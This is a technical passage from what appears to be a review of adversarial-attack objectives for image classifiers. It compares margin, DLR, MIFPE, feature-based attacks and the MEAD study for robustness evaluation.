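The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. Its gradient with respect to the logits is −1 for the true class, +1 for the highest wrong class and 0 for every other class, and these values don't shrink as the gap between the two logits grows. The loss still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. PGD with signed steps uses only the signs of the gradient, which an ordinary positive scaling factor doesn't change, so the factor would have to be large or small enough to push values outside the range of the number format.

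Carlini and Wagner arrived at the margin by comparing seven objectives. To find the smallest perturbation that produces a target label $t$, they minimised the perturbation's size plus a constant $c$ times an objective $f$. They designed each version of $f$ to reach zero when the network outputs $t$. One version used cross-entropy, four used the softmax probabilities in other ways, and two used the logits. They combined each objective with each of three methods for keeping the pixel values valid, and searched for a suitable $c$ each time.

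Three of the objectives that used probabilities often failed to find any adversarial example. The other four always succeeded, and the logit margin needed the smallest changes on average. With a parameter $\kappa$ that lets the attacker demand a confident mistake, the objective they adopted was

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right).$$

Carlini and Wagner attributed the larger changes under cross-entropy to its value varying so much during the search that no fixed constant $c$ keeps it in balance with the distance. PGD with a fixed budget has no distance term, so their result is weak evidence that the margin is also the better choice for PGD. Their new attacks fooled both distilled and ordinary networks every time.

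### DLR: a margin without a scale

Croce and Hein's DLR removes the remaining dependence on scale. If $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest logits, its formula is

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For logits of (6, 4, 1) with the first class true, DLR is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves this value unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. DLR lies between −1 and 0 on a correctly classified image and is positive only when the image is misclassified.

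The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. These are the logit gradients at (6, 4, 1), including MIFPE, a rescaled cross-entropy that the next part explains:

| Objective | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.124 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.12 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| MIFPE | −0.155 | 0.127 | 0.028 |

DLR is the only one whose gradient lowers the class 3 logit. This increases the denominator and brings the ratio closer to zero, but it doesn't help class 2 overtake class 1. The effect is strongest when classes 2 and 3 are nearly level. At logits (6, 1.1, 1), the gradient is about (−0.004, 0.200, −0.196), so the attack mostly separates the two wrong classes and hardly lowers the true one. Croce and Hein see the denominator as an advantage because it favours images on which the runner-up is close to the true class and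 well ahead of the third.

DLR needs at least three classes, since a two-class network has no third logit. The targeted version needs four:

$$L_{\text{DLR}}^{t} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

If the targeted loss kept the original denominator and the target were the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the objective would be −1 whatever the attack did.

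### MIFPE: cross-entropy at a fixed gap

The margin uses two logits and DLR uses three. Yu and Xu wanted to keep all of them, so they went back to cross-entropy and rescaled its input. Their objective, MIFPE (short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), is

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = L_{\text{CE}}\left(\frac{T\,z}{\Delta},\; y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)},$$

with $T$ set to about 1. Logits of (6, 4, 1) become (3, 2, 0.5), and so do logits of (600, 400, 100). The gap between the top two is now always 1, which is far from the point where anything underflows.

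The program has to treat $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. With two classes, the scaled gap is 1 on every correctly classified image, so the objective is 0.31 on all of them, and differentiating through $\Delta$ as well would give a gradient of zero. Holding $\Delta$ constant gives a useful gradient, but the objective's value still doesn't measure how close an image is to the boundary. An optimiser that adjusts its step size according to whether the objective has risen, as APGD does, should therefore track something else, such as the margin.

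### Why an intermediate scale is best

Yu and Xu chose $T = 1$ by experiment. Yu and colleagues later derived a scale from a bound on the rounding error and called the resulting objective T-MIFPE.

Suppose the attack multiplies all logits by $c = t/\Delta$ before it computes cross-entropy. While the image is still correctly classified, the part of the pixel gradient that closes the gap between the top two logits is

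$$c\left(1 - p^{c}_{(1)}\right)\nabla_x\left(z_{(2)} - z_{(1)}\right),$$

where $p^{c}_{(1)}$ is the highest probability after rescaling. Yu and colleagues assume that rounding adds an error of at most a fixed size, $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers. The relative error is then at most that size divided by the size of the expression above. The last factor doesn't depend on $c$, so the bound is lowest where

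$$g(t) = c\left(1 - p^{c}_{(1)}\right)$$

is highest. Increasing the scale raises $c$ in proportion, but it also brings the highest probability closer to 1, so the factor in brackets eventually shrinks exponentially. With two classes and $\Delta = 1$, the function is simply $t/(1+e^t)$:

| $t$ | 0.1 | 1 | 1.28 | 5 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(t)$ | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.0000007 |

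The maximum is at about 1.28. For any number of classes, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\,B\,(B-1)}{-S}, \quad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}, \quad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{(1)})\,e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}.$$

$B$ and $S$ depend on $t$ through $c$, so we solve this equation numerically. For logits of (6, 4, 1), the solution is about 1.12.

T-MIFPE recomputes the scale before every step, since each step changes the logits. Once the image is misclassified, it uses another rule,

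$$t^* = \max\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda\,\Delta}{z_{(1)} - z_y}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the underflow limit, 103.28 in 32-bit arithmetic. In that phase the relevant part of the gradient keeps growing with the scale, so the rule raises the scale until the true class's exponential is about to underflow. This matters little in a fixed-budget test, where the attack has already succeeded.

Since the calculated scale is usually close to 1, T-MIFPE is unlikely to do much better than MIFPE. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the two usually differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and MIFPE was slightly stronger on both ImageNet classifiers.

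### Is rounding really the reason?

The underflow argument is solid because a zero gradient can't guide an attack. The claim that ordinary rounding error also weakens cross-entropy when the gaps are small is less convincing. A floating-point number keeps about the same number of significant digits whatever its size, so a smaller $c$ does not by itself make the gradient less accurate. Small scales do worse in the derivation because it assumes a fixed absolute error.

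Yu and Xu's experiments are also evidence against the rounding explanation. They attacked a TRADES network at many fixed values of $T$ in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. With higher precision, complete failure occurred only at larger values of $T$, but robust accuracy otherwise followed a similar pattern. Ordinary PGD gave nearly the same result at all three precisions. Yu and Xu conclude that more precision is not a practical solution. But 64-bit numbers are about 500 million times more precise than 32-bit ones, so using them should have helped if rounding were weakening the attack.

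A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes how cross-entropy weights the wrong classes. At (6, 4, 1), the weight on class 2 is $e^{3c}$ times the weight on class 3, or about 20 times with the original logits and 4.5 times with MIFPE's. With a very small $c$, the two weights are almost equal, and the attack wastes part of each step on classes that have little chance of overtaking the true one. With a very large $c$, nearly all the weight is on the runner-up. As the gap between the top two logits closes during the attack, MIFPE's $c$ grows, which shifts more of the weight to the runner-up.

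This would explain a result that underflow cannot. On a network trained with hypersphere embedding, Yu and Xu found gaps below 1, yet replacing cross-entropy with MIFPE lowered robust accuracy from 61.43% to 53.85%. MIFPE enlarges such small gaps, which makes the softmax less even. A tester can use MIFPE without knowing why it helps.

### What the margin and DLR leave out

An attack that ignores most of the logits can miss some misclassifications. When several wrong classes are close behind the true one, the margin uses only the highest of them, which may change from one step to the next. Cross-entropy and MIFPE push towards all of them at once. Both the margin and DLR were weaker than plain cross-entropy on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and Xu tested.

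Yu and Xu tested whether the missing logits were responsible by scaling up the logits of a TRADES network until the exponentials of the lower-ranked classes underflowed, which removed those classes from the gradient. The attack was stronger when more logits contributed to the gradient. But removing more classes required a larger scale, which also changed the weights of the remaining classes in the gradient, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of logits from the effect of the scale.

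### Imbalanced gradients

The margin can also fail when its gradient is large and accurate. Its gradient is a sum of two terms:

$$\nabla_x\left(\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y\right) = \nabla_x \max_{i\neq y} z_i + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attack can fail when one term of the margin dominates and points the wrong way. Suppose an image has a single pixel, and moving it right lowers the true logit by 3 per unit and the wrong logit by 1. The margin, which is the wrong logit minus the true logit, rises by 2 per unit, so the attack moves right. Suppose also that the true logit soon stops falling and the label never changes on that side. An attack on the wrong logit alone would have moved left from the start, and might have succeeded because the wrong logit would have kept rising and overtaken the true one.

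In a real image this can happen at every pixel. Ma and colleagues therefore take the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs and split them by which term is larger. They add up the absolute margin gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means neither term dominates overall. Several defended CIFAR-10 networks had much higher ratios than a network with standard adversarial training.

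They then ran 20 steps of PGD with each term separately. On the standard adversarially trained network, each term alone was weaker than the full margin, as expected. On four networks with other defences, maximising only the highest wrong logit was stronger than maximising the margin. Cross-entropy did about as well on these four as lowering the true logit alone, so it has the same problem. In one case the attack could succeed by raising the true logit, which both objectives are designed to lower.

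One cause is label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class less than the full probability and to spread the rest evenly over the other classes. This tends to flatten the wrong logits, so their gradients become small compared with the true class's. Ma and colleagues trained networks with and without it:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under their attack |
|---|---|---|
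| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appears to improve the adversarially trained network's robustness by almost six points when measured with PGD alone, but there is no improvement under the other attack.

The usual tests for gradient masking don't detect the problem. On the four networks, PGD was stronger than single-step FGSM, an unlimited perturbation budget produced a 100% success rate, and transfer attacks were weaker than white-box ones, all as expected without gradient masking. More computation helps little. On a network trained with a method called adversarial interpolation, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%, and adding momentum made the attack slightly weaker.

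Ma and colleagues' attack, Margin Decomposition, optimizes one term of the margin for the first 20 steps and the full margin for the next 80. Each restart switches to the other term for the first stage. On the adversarial interpolation network, the attack reduced accuracy to 45.07%, compared with 73.05% for PGD. Starting with the full margin and finishing with the single terms lowered the success rate slightly, from 45.18% to 43.17%.

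Margin Decomposition starts with steps of twice the budget, while Ma and colleagues' PGD used steps of a tenth of the budget, so part of the gain comes from step size rather than from splitting the margin. In Croce and Hein's earlier tests of cross-entropy on the same network, increasing the step from a quarter of the budget to twice the budget lowered accuracy from 71.42% to 62.52%. Larger steps thus seem to account for a substantial part of the improvement, but not most of it.

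### Matching the remedy to the cause

Dividing the logits by a constant prevents underflow, but it can't correct imbalanced gradients, because it shrinks both terms of the margin by the same factor. MIFPE and T-MIFPE should therefore help little when imbalance is the main problem. Ma and colleagues identified six defences as susceptible to imbalanced gradients, including MMA training, which is designed to increase the distance from each image to the decision boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, Yu and colleagues measured 47.69% accuracy under attack with cross-entropy and 47.05% with T-MIFPE, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%.

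DLR is a partial exception. When the wrong logits are nearly equal, as label smoothing tends to make them, DLR puts very little weight on the true logit, which is often the dominant term. This may be why DLR reduced the adversarial interpolation network's accuracy to 52.87% in Ma and colleagues' tests, while the ordinary margin reduced it only to 73.12%. They used APGD with DLR but not with the margin, but the optimiser is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Croce and Hein's APGD with cross-entropy still left accuracy at 69.36%.

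Two quick tests can distinguish the causes. If a cross-entropy attack finds many more errors after the tester divides all logits by 10 or 100, it had missed them because of the logits' scale, and an attack using the margin, DLR or MIFPE loss should find them too. If maximising the highest wrong logit alone finds more errors than maximising the margin, the gradients are imbalanced, and the tester should run Margin Decomposition or another attack that explores more than one direction.

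## Objectives that use the network's internal features

Cross-entropy, the margin and their variants depend on the network's final scores, so their gradients pass back through every layer. A feature-based objective instead depends on the activations of a hidden layer, which are the numbers it passes to the next layer. An attacker can push these activations towards those of another image, suppress the ones that support the current prediction, or use them to get a better gradient for causing an error.

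### What a hidden-layer gradient leaves out

Let $\phi_k(x')$ be the vector of activations that the perturbed image produces in layer $k$. For an objective $L$ that depends only on this vector, the gradient for pixel value $x'_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_j} = \sum_m \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_{k,m}}\,\frac{\partial \phi_{k,m}}{\partial x'_j}.$$

This formula does not include any layer above $k$. A developer can stop a cross-entropy attack by multiplying all logits by 100, but this does not change the gradient of a feature-based objective.

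The drawback is that the objective doesn't account for how the remaining layers turn the activations into a label. Suppose the last hidden layer has three activations. The true class's logit equals the first, the only wrong class's logit equals the second, and the third affects neither. If the clean image gives (3, 1, 0), an attack that changes the activations to (3, 1, 10) moves them a cosine distance of 0.70 from the clean vector without changing the label, while one that changes them to (1.9, 2.1, 0) causes an error at a distance of only 0.13.

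In real networks, many changes to the internal activations leave the label unchanged. If the last hidden layer has 4,096 activations and there are 1,000 classes, the differences between the logits depend on at most 999 directions in feature space. Moving the activations along any of the other directions, of which there are at least 3,097, does not change the label.

### Matching the features of another image

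Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image $x$ and a guide image $x_g$ from another class. They looked for a small change to the source that would give it the guide's activations in a chosen layer:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attack objective is the negative of this squared distance. It contains no label, but if the features matched the guide's exactly, the network would predict the same label for both images, because the layers above $k$ would receive the same input and compute the same logits. The gradient is normally nonzero at the clean image, so the attack doesn't need a random start. An objective that maximised the squared distance from the image's own clean features would need one, because its gradient, like that of KL divergence,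 is zero at the clean image.

Sabour and colleagues ran white-box attacks, mostly on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. They used L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser, instead of PGD. When they matched the last hidden layer on 100 random source–guide pairs, CaffeNet assigned the guide's label to 95% of the attacked images and the source's label to none. Several other networks assigned the guide's label to 97% to 100% of the attacked images.

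How closely an attack can match the guide depends on the layer. In the last hidden layer, the attack reduced the distance to the guide to about 12% of its original value on average, but with the same budget in the second convolutional layer, it reduced the distance only to about 66%. An attack on an early layer therefore relies on the later layers to amplify an incomplete match.

Sabour and colleagues compared how their attack and one that directly optimises for a wrong label affect the network's features. In the last hidden layer, images from their attack shared 12% of their active units with the source image, compared with 39% for the label attack. In the third convolutional layer, the figures were 60% and 85%. They didn't report success rates for the two attacks under the same budget, so the experiment doesn't show which objective causes more errors.

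Three of their other results limit what feature matching can do as a robustness test:

- On networks with random weights, the attack could also bring the features close to the guide's. These networks have learned nothing, so a close match is not in itself evidence of a flaw in what a classifier has learned.
- When they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the distance to the guide never fell below 80%. Feature matching therefore needs many steps, and a single step in the style of FGSM is a poor substitute.
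- On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the attack worked for some images, but for others they had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible.

The last of these matters most here, because most comparisons of objectives use those two datasets. The tester also has to choose the guide. If an attack with one guide fails, another guide might still have worked, much as a failed targeted attack leaves the other target labels untested.

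### Disrupting the features behind the prediction

The Feature Disruptive Attack needs no guide image. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) designed it to weaken the activations in each layer that support the current prediction and strengthen the others. They had no exact way to tell which activations support a prediction, so they counted an activation as supporting if it was above the clean image's average over all channels at that position.

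If $S_i$ is the supporting group in layer $i$ and $N_i$ the other group, the attack maximises

$$L_{\text{FDA}} = \sum_i \left(\log \|\phi_{i,N_i}(x')\|_2 - \log \|\phi_{i,S_i}(x')\|_2\right),$$

where the sum runs over every nonlinearity in the network. The groups stay fixed during the attack.

For example, a layer with a single position might have clean activations of (4, 3, 1, 0). Their average is 2, so the first two are the supporting ones. The norm of these two is 5 and the norm of the other two is 1, so the layer contributes $\log(1/5) = -1.61$ to the objective. The gradient with respect to the activations is (−0.16, −0.12, 1, 0). An attack that changes the activations to (2, 1.5, 2, 0) raises the layer's contribution to −0.22, whether or not the predicted label changes.

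Each term is the logarithm of a ratio, so multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 doesn't change it. A layer therefore can't dominate the sum just because its activations are large. DLR is similarly unaffected by the scale of the logits.

### More damage, but not always more errors

Ganeshan and colleagues compared FDA with PGD on 5,000 images like those in ImageNet. One version of PGD maximised cross-entropy, with the network's own prediction in place of the true label, and another used the margin. All attacks had the same budget and took five steps. The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed:

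| Network | L∞ budget (0–255 scale) | Cross-entropy | Margin | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4 | 99.90% | 99.90% | 97.80% |
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 99.50% | 99.60% | 97.69% |
| Inception-v3 | 4 | 99.20% | 99.10% | 99.80% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 4 | 94.18% | 94.58% | 99.60% |
| PNASNet-Large | 4 | 92.60% | 92.40% | 99.00% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 8 | 97.89% | 97.69% | 99.70% |
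| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 8 | 91.27% | 89.66% | 99.70% |
| Network trained with adversarial logit pairing | 8 | 85.04% | 87.15% | 80.02% |

The fooling rate also counts changes from a wrong label to the right one, so it differs slightly from the attack success rate.

FDA was stronger on five of the eight networks and weaker on the other three. It trailed by the most on the network that resisted all the attacks best, which was trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that encourages similar logits for clean and attacked images. With a budget of 16 and ten steps, the margin was still the strongest objective on that network at 98.29%, followed by cross-entropy at 96.99% and FDA at 94.28%. Every attack in the table changed the label on at least 89% of images for the other two defended networks, so those results give little evidence of whether FDA can break a strong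 defence.

The difference between damaging features and changing labels is clearest on ResNet-152. In a separate test with a budget of 8 and ten steps, FDA moved the activations just before the logits to an average cosine distance of 0.81 from their clean values, compared with 0.49 for cross-entropy and 0.37 for the margin objective. The ranking by feature damage was therefore the reverse of the ranking by changed labels, although the two tests used different budgets.

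Ganeshan and colleagues argue that the fooling rate alone doesn't capture an attack's full effect, and they add two measures based on how the network ranks the 1,000 classes. On ResNet-152, the label predicted after a cross-entropy attack had ranked 21st on average before the attack, while the label predicted after FDA had ranked 413th. The original label fell to 247th place with cross-entropy and to 380th with FDA. The difference matters if mistaking a dog for a lorry does more harm than mistaking it for another breed of dog. Robust accuracy counts either mistake as one error, so it doesn't reflect the extra damage FDA does.

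It is less clear why cross-entropy did worse on the last two undefended networks. Ganeshan and colleagues blame vanishing gradients in deeper networks. Saturation of the softmax can't be the main reason, because the margin doesn't use the softmax and did no better. The gradient may instead deteriorate on its way back through the layers, which would affect FDA less because it has a term at every layer. But ResNet-152 is also very deep, and FDA did worse there. Five steps is also very few for PGD, and cross-entropy might have caught up if given more.

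Their comparison includes neither KL divergence nor Gini impurity. Granese and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but with different networks and budgets, so the two sets of results cannot be meaningfully combined into one ranking.

### Using hidden layers to find misclassifications

LAFEAT, short for latent features, uses hidden layers but keeps misclassification as the goal. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, proceed in four steps:

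1. They freeze the network under attack, so that its weights no longer change.
2. They train a small classifier on the features of each residual block (a group of layers), using the original training data.
3. They run PGD on an objective that combines the logits of these classifiers.
4. They give the resulting image to the original network and check its label.

The objective is

$$L_{\text{LAFEAT}} = L_{\text{sur}}\left(\sum_l \lambda_l\, h_l\left(\phi_l(x')\right),\; y\right), \qquad \sum_l \lambda_l = 1,$$

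where $h_l$ is the classifier for block $l$, $\lambda_l$ its weight and $L_{\text{sur}}$ a loss on logits. The added classifiers address the main weakness of plain feature damage. A change to the features raises the objective only if it makes some classifier doubt the true class, so the attack has no reason to spend its budget on features that have nothing to do with the label.

Objectives that use internal features can also provide a usable gradient when the gradient from the network's output is nearly zero. Suppose a two-class network outputs logits of (60, 40) for an image. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is about $(0,\ 2\times10^{-9})$. A classifier on a hidden layer gives logits of (3, 2) for the same image. With a weight of 0.9 on the hidden layer and 0.1 on the output, the combined logits are (8.7, 5.8), and the gradient with respect to them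 is about (−0.05, 0.05).

Yu, Gao and Xu tested whether attacks on hidden layers can work by running 100 steps of PGD against one block at a time in seven defended networks. Attacks on an early block often changed the final label, although the networks had seemed robust to ordinary PGD. They conclude that a network's loss can be flat around an image even though its hidden features are not.

Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy is a weak baseline on two of the seven networks, because the neural level sets network has very large logits and the adversarial interpolation network has imbalanced gradients. Part of the gain may come simply from avoiding these problems with the output. Dividing the logits by a constant can also do this on the neural level sets network.

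The complete attack also uses momentum, a step-size schedule, several target labels and other losses in place of cross-entropy. With these additions, it matched the best attack then listed on a public leaderboard for a TRADES network, so that result can't be credited to using the hidden layers alone.

Vulnerable hidden layers don't guarantee a stronger attack. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that the hidden layers of networks trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues are highly vulnerable to perturbations, but the attack based on this finding was only about as strong as PGD. One reason may be that an attacker who can change only the image can produce only the activations that images within the perturbation budget allow.

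Yu, Gao and Xu call LAFEAT much more efficient than its competitors, but Yu and colleagues, in the later work that introduced T-MIFPE, list it among methods that often need substantial extra computation. Both can be true, because LAFEAT may need fewer steps per image but requires the tester to train a set of classifiers for every network first. It would then save computation overall only if the tester attacks many images. Yu and colleagues also note that attacks of this kind still overestimate the robustness of ensemble defences, which combine several networks.

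### When the image has to fool a different model

All the results so far concern attacks on the same network used to compute the perturbation. The case for feature-based objectives is different in a transfer attack, where the target is another network. An attack on the output only has to push the image across the source network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie elsewhere. If the two networks rely on similar features, a perturbation that destroys those features should do more harm to both.

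Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified an average of 54% of the images from their feature-matching attack, but usually did not give them the guide's label. Removing the source's features therefore seems to transfer better than matching the guide's. However, the 54% may include images that the other networks would have misclassified without any attack, and there is no cross-entropy figure to compare it with.

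Ganeshan and colleagues compared objectives by attacking Show-and-Tell, an image-captioning system. Its developers started from Inception-v3 and trained it for another two million steps. The attacker had access only to the original Inception-v3 and used a budget of 8 and ten steps. CIDEr measures how closely the captions match human-written ones, and SPICE focuses on whether they describe the right content. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

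| Input to the captioning system | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 103.21 | 18.07 |
| Cross-entropy attack | 47.95 | 9.60 |
| Cross-entropy attack with momentum | 49.23 | 10.02 |
| Attack targeting the least likely class | 47.13 | 9.45 |
| FDA | 4.90 | 2.04 |
| White noise instead of an image | 2.84 | 1.00 |

The captions were hardly better after FDA than captions for pure noise, while the system kept almost half its score after the other attacks. This gap is far larger than any in the white-box table, where FDA and cross-entropy differed by less than nine percentage points.

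Captioning suits FDA particularly well because a caption can still be partly right if the features retain some of the image's content, whereas a classifier is wrong as soon as another class scores highest. The target was also fine-tuned from the source network and probably kept many of its features. The result is therefore good evidence that feature damage transfers to a fine-tuned copy, but much weaker evidence that it transfers between classifiers that different developers trained separately.

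Processing the image between the attack and the classifier creates a similar problem. Ganeshan and colleagues tested eight such defences on Inception-ResNet-v2 with a budget of 16. With JPEG compression, FDA changed the label of 96.18% of images, cross-entropy 79.82% and the margin objective 31.83%. FDA was strongest and the margin weakest with all eight defences. Without processing, and with a budget of 4, the margin was as strong as cross-entropy on the same network.

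This is probably because their margin objective has a cut-off at zero. The attack stops just past the decision boundary, once the label has changed, and a little compression can undo the change. Cross-entropy has no such cut-off, so the attack continues beyond that point. An attacker who wants to use the margin here can set Carlini and Wagner's parameter $\kappa$ above zero, so that the attack continues until the wrong class has a clear lead.

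## Testing an undefended classifier and its detector

Granese and colleagues compared cross-entropy, KL divergence, Gini impurity and Fisher–Rao distance on undefended classifiers. Their evaluation framework, MEAD, runs each gradient-based attack four times on the same clean image, changing only the objective. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, for CIFAR-10. They built MEAD mainly to test detectors, which are programs that flag adversarial images so that a system can reject them. Their experiments therefore measure both how often attacks with each objective fool the classifier and how often the resulting images get past a detector.

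### Success rates on CIFAR-10

These are the attack success rates for PGD at two L1 budgets:

| L1 budget | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Gini impurity | Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 31% | 27% | 25% |
| 40 | 95% | 62% | 70% | 54% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L1 budget of 40, spread evenly, allows a change of only 0.013 per value on the 0–1 scale, or about three levels out of 255.

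Cross-entropy has the highest success rate at both budgets, and it also led on MNIST. Among the others, KL has a higher success rate than Gini impurity at a budget of 5 but a lower one at 40, so results from a single budget are not enough to rank these two.

KL achieves 69% of cross-entropy's success rate at the small budget and 65% at the large one. Fisher–Rao distance achieves 56% and 57%, while Gini impurity rises from 60% to 74%. A larger budget therefore helps Gini impurity catch up with cross-entropy but barely changes how the other two compare with it, which suggests that Gini impurity is weaker than cross-entropy for a different reason than they are.

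### Does the training loss explain it?

Granese and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's lead to its use in training the classifiers. This is plausible because training made the loss small on ordinary images, and an attack that increases it undoes what training achieved.

One problem with this explanation is that the objectives differ only in their gradients with respect to the logits, so the training loss can affect their ranking only through the logits the trained network produces. Training with cross-entropy makes clean predictions confident, and on a confident, correct prediction, KL's gradient is nearly the same as cross-entropy's. Training with cross-entropy should therefore bring the two objectives closer together, except at the start of the attack.

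The other problem is that an objective evidently doesn't need to match the training loss to be strong. Developers don't normally train with the margin objective, but it does well on undefended classifiers. Carlini and Wagner needed smaller changes with it than with cross-entropy. On the five undefended ImageNet networks that Ganeshan and colleagues attacked, the fooling rates of the two objectives never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

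The MNIST result can't show whether the explanation is right, because both of MEAD's classifiers were trained with the same loss function. If it is right, the ranking should change on a network trained with a different one.

### Does knowing the true label explain it?

Cross-entropy is the only one of the four objectives that uses the true label. But when the classifier labels an image correctly, its prediction is the true label, so the true label gives an attacker no extra information. The ResNet-18 in the 2023 paper by Granese and colleagues labelled 93.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If MEAD's network was about as accurate, the true label could make a difference on only about 7% of images, too few to explain cross-entropy's lead of at least 25 percentage points at the larger budget.

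Ganeshan and colleagues' cross-entropy attack used the predicted label instead of the true one and still changed the prediction on more than 92% of images for every undefended network. Cross-entropy's use of a one-hot label, whether true or predicted, seems to matter because the gradient then lowers the labelled class's score from the first step.

### Why the success of KL levels off

KL and Fisher–Rao distance have no usable gradient at the clean image, where FGSM and BIM start. This can't fully explain the L1 results, because MEAD uses only PGD under L1, and Granese and colleagues describe PGD as starting from random noise. Some attack libraries turn the random start off by default, so anyone repeating the comparison should check this setting. Still, the KL attack's 62% success rate means it left its starting point on most images, through either a random start or rounding errors.

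A random start can also send a KL or Fisher–Rao attack towards more confidence in the correct class, and a larger budget doesn't correct this. That would explain why KL's success rate levels off well below cross-entropy's as the budget grows, and why the ratio between the two rates is almost the same at budgets of 5 and 40. In the linear two-class model, half of all starts go in the wrong direction. The observed ratios, between 56% and 69%, are somewhat higher than the 50% this implies, which is plausible for a deep network with ten classes.

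Very confident predictions could produce a similar plateau. If the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 both before and after the random start, the KL gradient's entry for that class is zero, and its other entries are tiny differences of either sign. Cross-entropy's entry for the true class is also zero, but its entries for the wrong classes are still positive, so they point in a useful direction. A tester can distinguish the two causes by recording the true class's logit during the failed attacks, which should rise if the attack went the wrong way and hardly change if it got stuck.

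### Why Gini impurity catches up

With two classes, as in MEAD's toy problem of points drawn from two Gaussian clouds, Gini impurity can hardly bring accuracy below 50%, because it gathers the points at the decision boundary. With ten classes the lower limit on accuracy is less strict. Suppose an attack ends at a near-tie between $m$ classes, one of them the true class, and small differences decide the label at random. The chance of a wrong label is then

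$$\frac{m-1}{m},$$

which is 50% for two classes, 67% for three, 75% for four and 90% for all ten. Once the top two classes are level, Gini impurity rewards the attack for raising a third, then a fourth. A larger budget lets the attack reach ties between more classes, so its success rate should keep rising.

This fits the CIFAR-10 figures. Gini impurity's success relative to cross-entropy rises from 60% at one budget, between the values for two and three classes, to 74% at the other, close to the value for four. Two budgets are not much evidence, and real attacks won't end in exact ties. But unlike the training-loss explanation, this argument explains why Gini impurity overtakes KL.

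### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result if the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest of MEAD's design:

| Explanation | Change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Train the same networks with squared error and repeat all four attacks | Cross-entropy loses most of its lead |
| True label | Give the cross-entropy attack the predicted label | Cross-entropy's success rate falls clearly |
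| Bad starts | Take the first step of the KL and Fisher–Rao attacks with cross-entropy, or use several starts | Both come close to cross-entropy |
| Stopping at the boundary | Keep the first misclassified image in each Gini attack | Gini impurity comes close to cross-entropy |

If chance at the start explains KL's failures, the test with several starts should raise its success rate by a predictable amount. Suppose that KL can fool the classifier on the same 95% of images as cross-entropy, and that each start independently has a 65% chance of going the right way. One start then gives the observed 62%, two should give about 83%, and five almost 95%. If KL stays near 62% with five starts, the attack is failing on the same images every time, and chance at the start isn't the reason.

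Squared error is a convenient alternative for the training test because it also works with ordinary labels. But it would probably change how confident the network is, and confidence affects KL, Fisher–Rao distance and cross-entropy in different ways. The experimenter should also compare the attacks on images with similar clean probabilities, because otherwise a change in the ranking could come from confidence alone.

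On the available evidence, bad starts best explain why KL and Fisher–Rao distance do worse than cross-entropy in MEAD, and stopping at the boundary best explains why Gini impurity does. If these explanations are right, cross-entropy leads mostly because the other three objectives are weak, and its lead gives little reason to expect it to beat a margin objective.

### Cross-entropy against the logits on ImageNet

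MEAD's comparison of objectives does not include a version of PGD that maximises a function of the logits. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared cross-entropy with logit-based objectives on undefended ImageNet classifiers, but in targeted attacks and mainly by speed. It counted the iterations each attack needed to create an adversarial example while holding the total perturbation constant.

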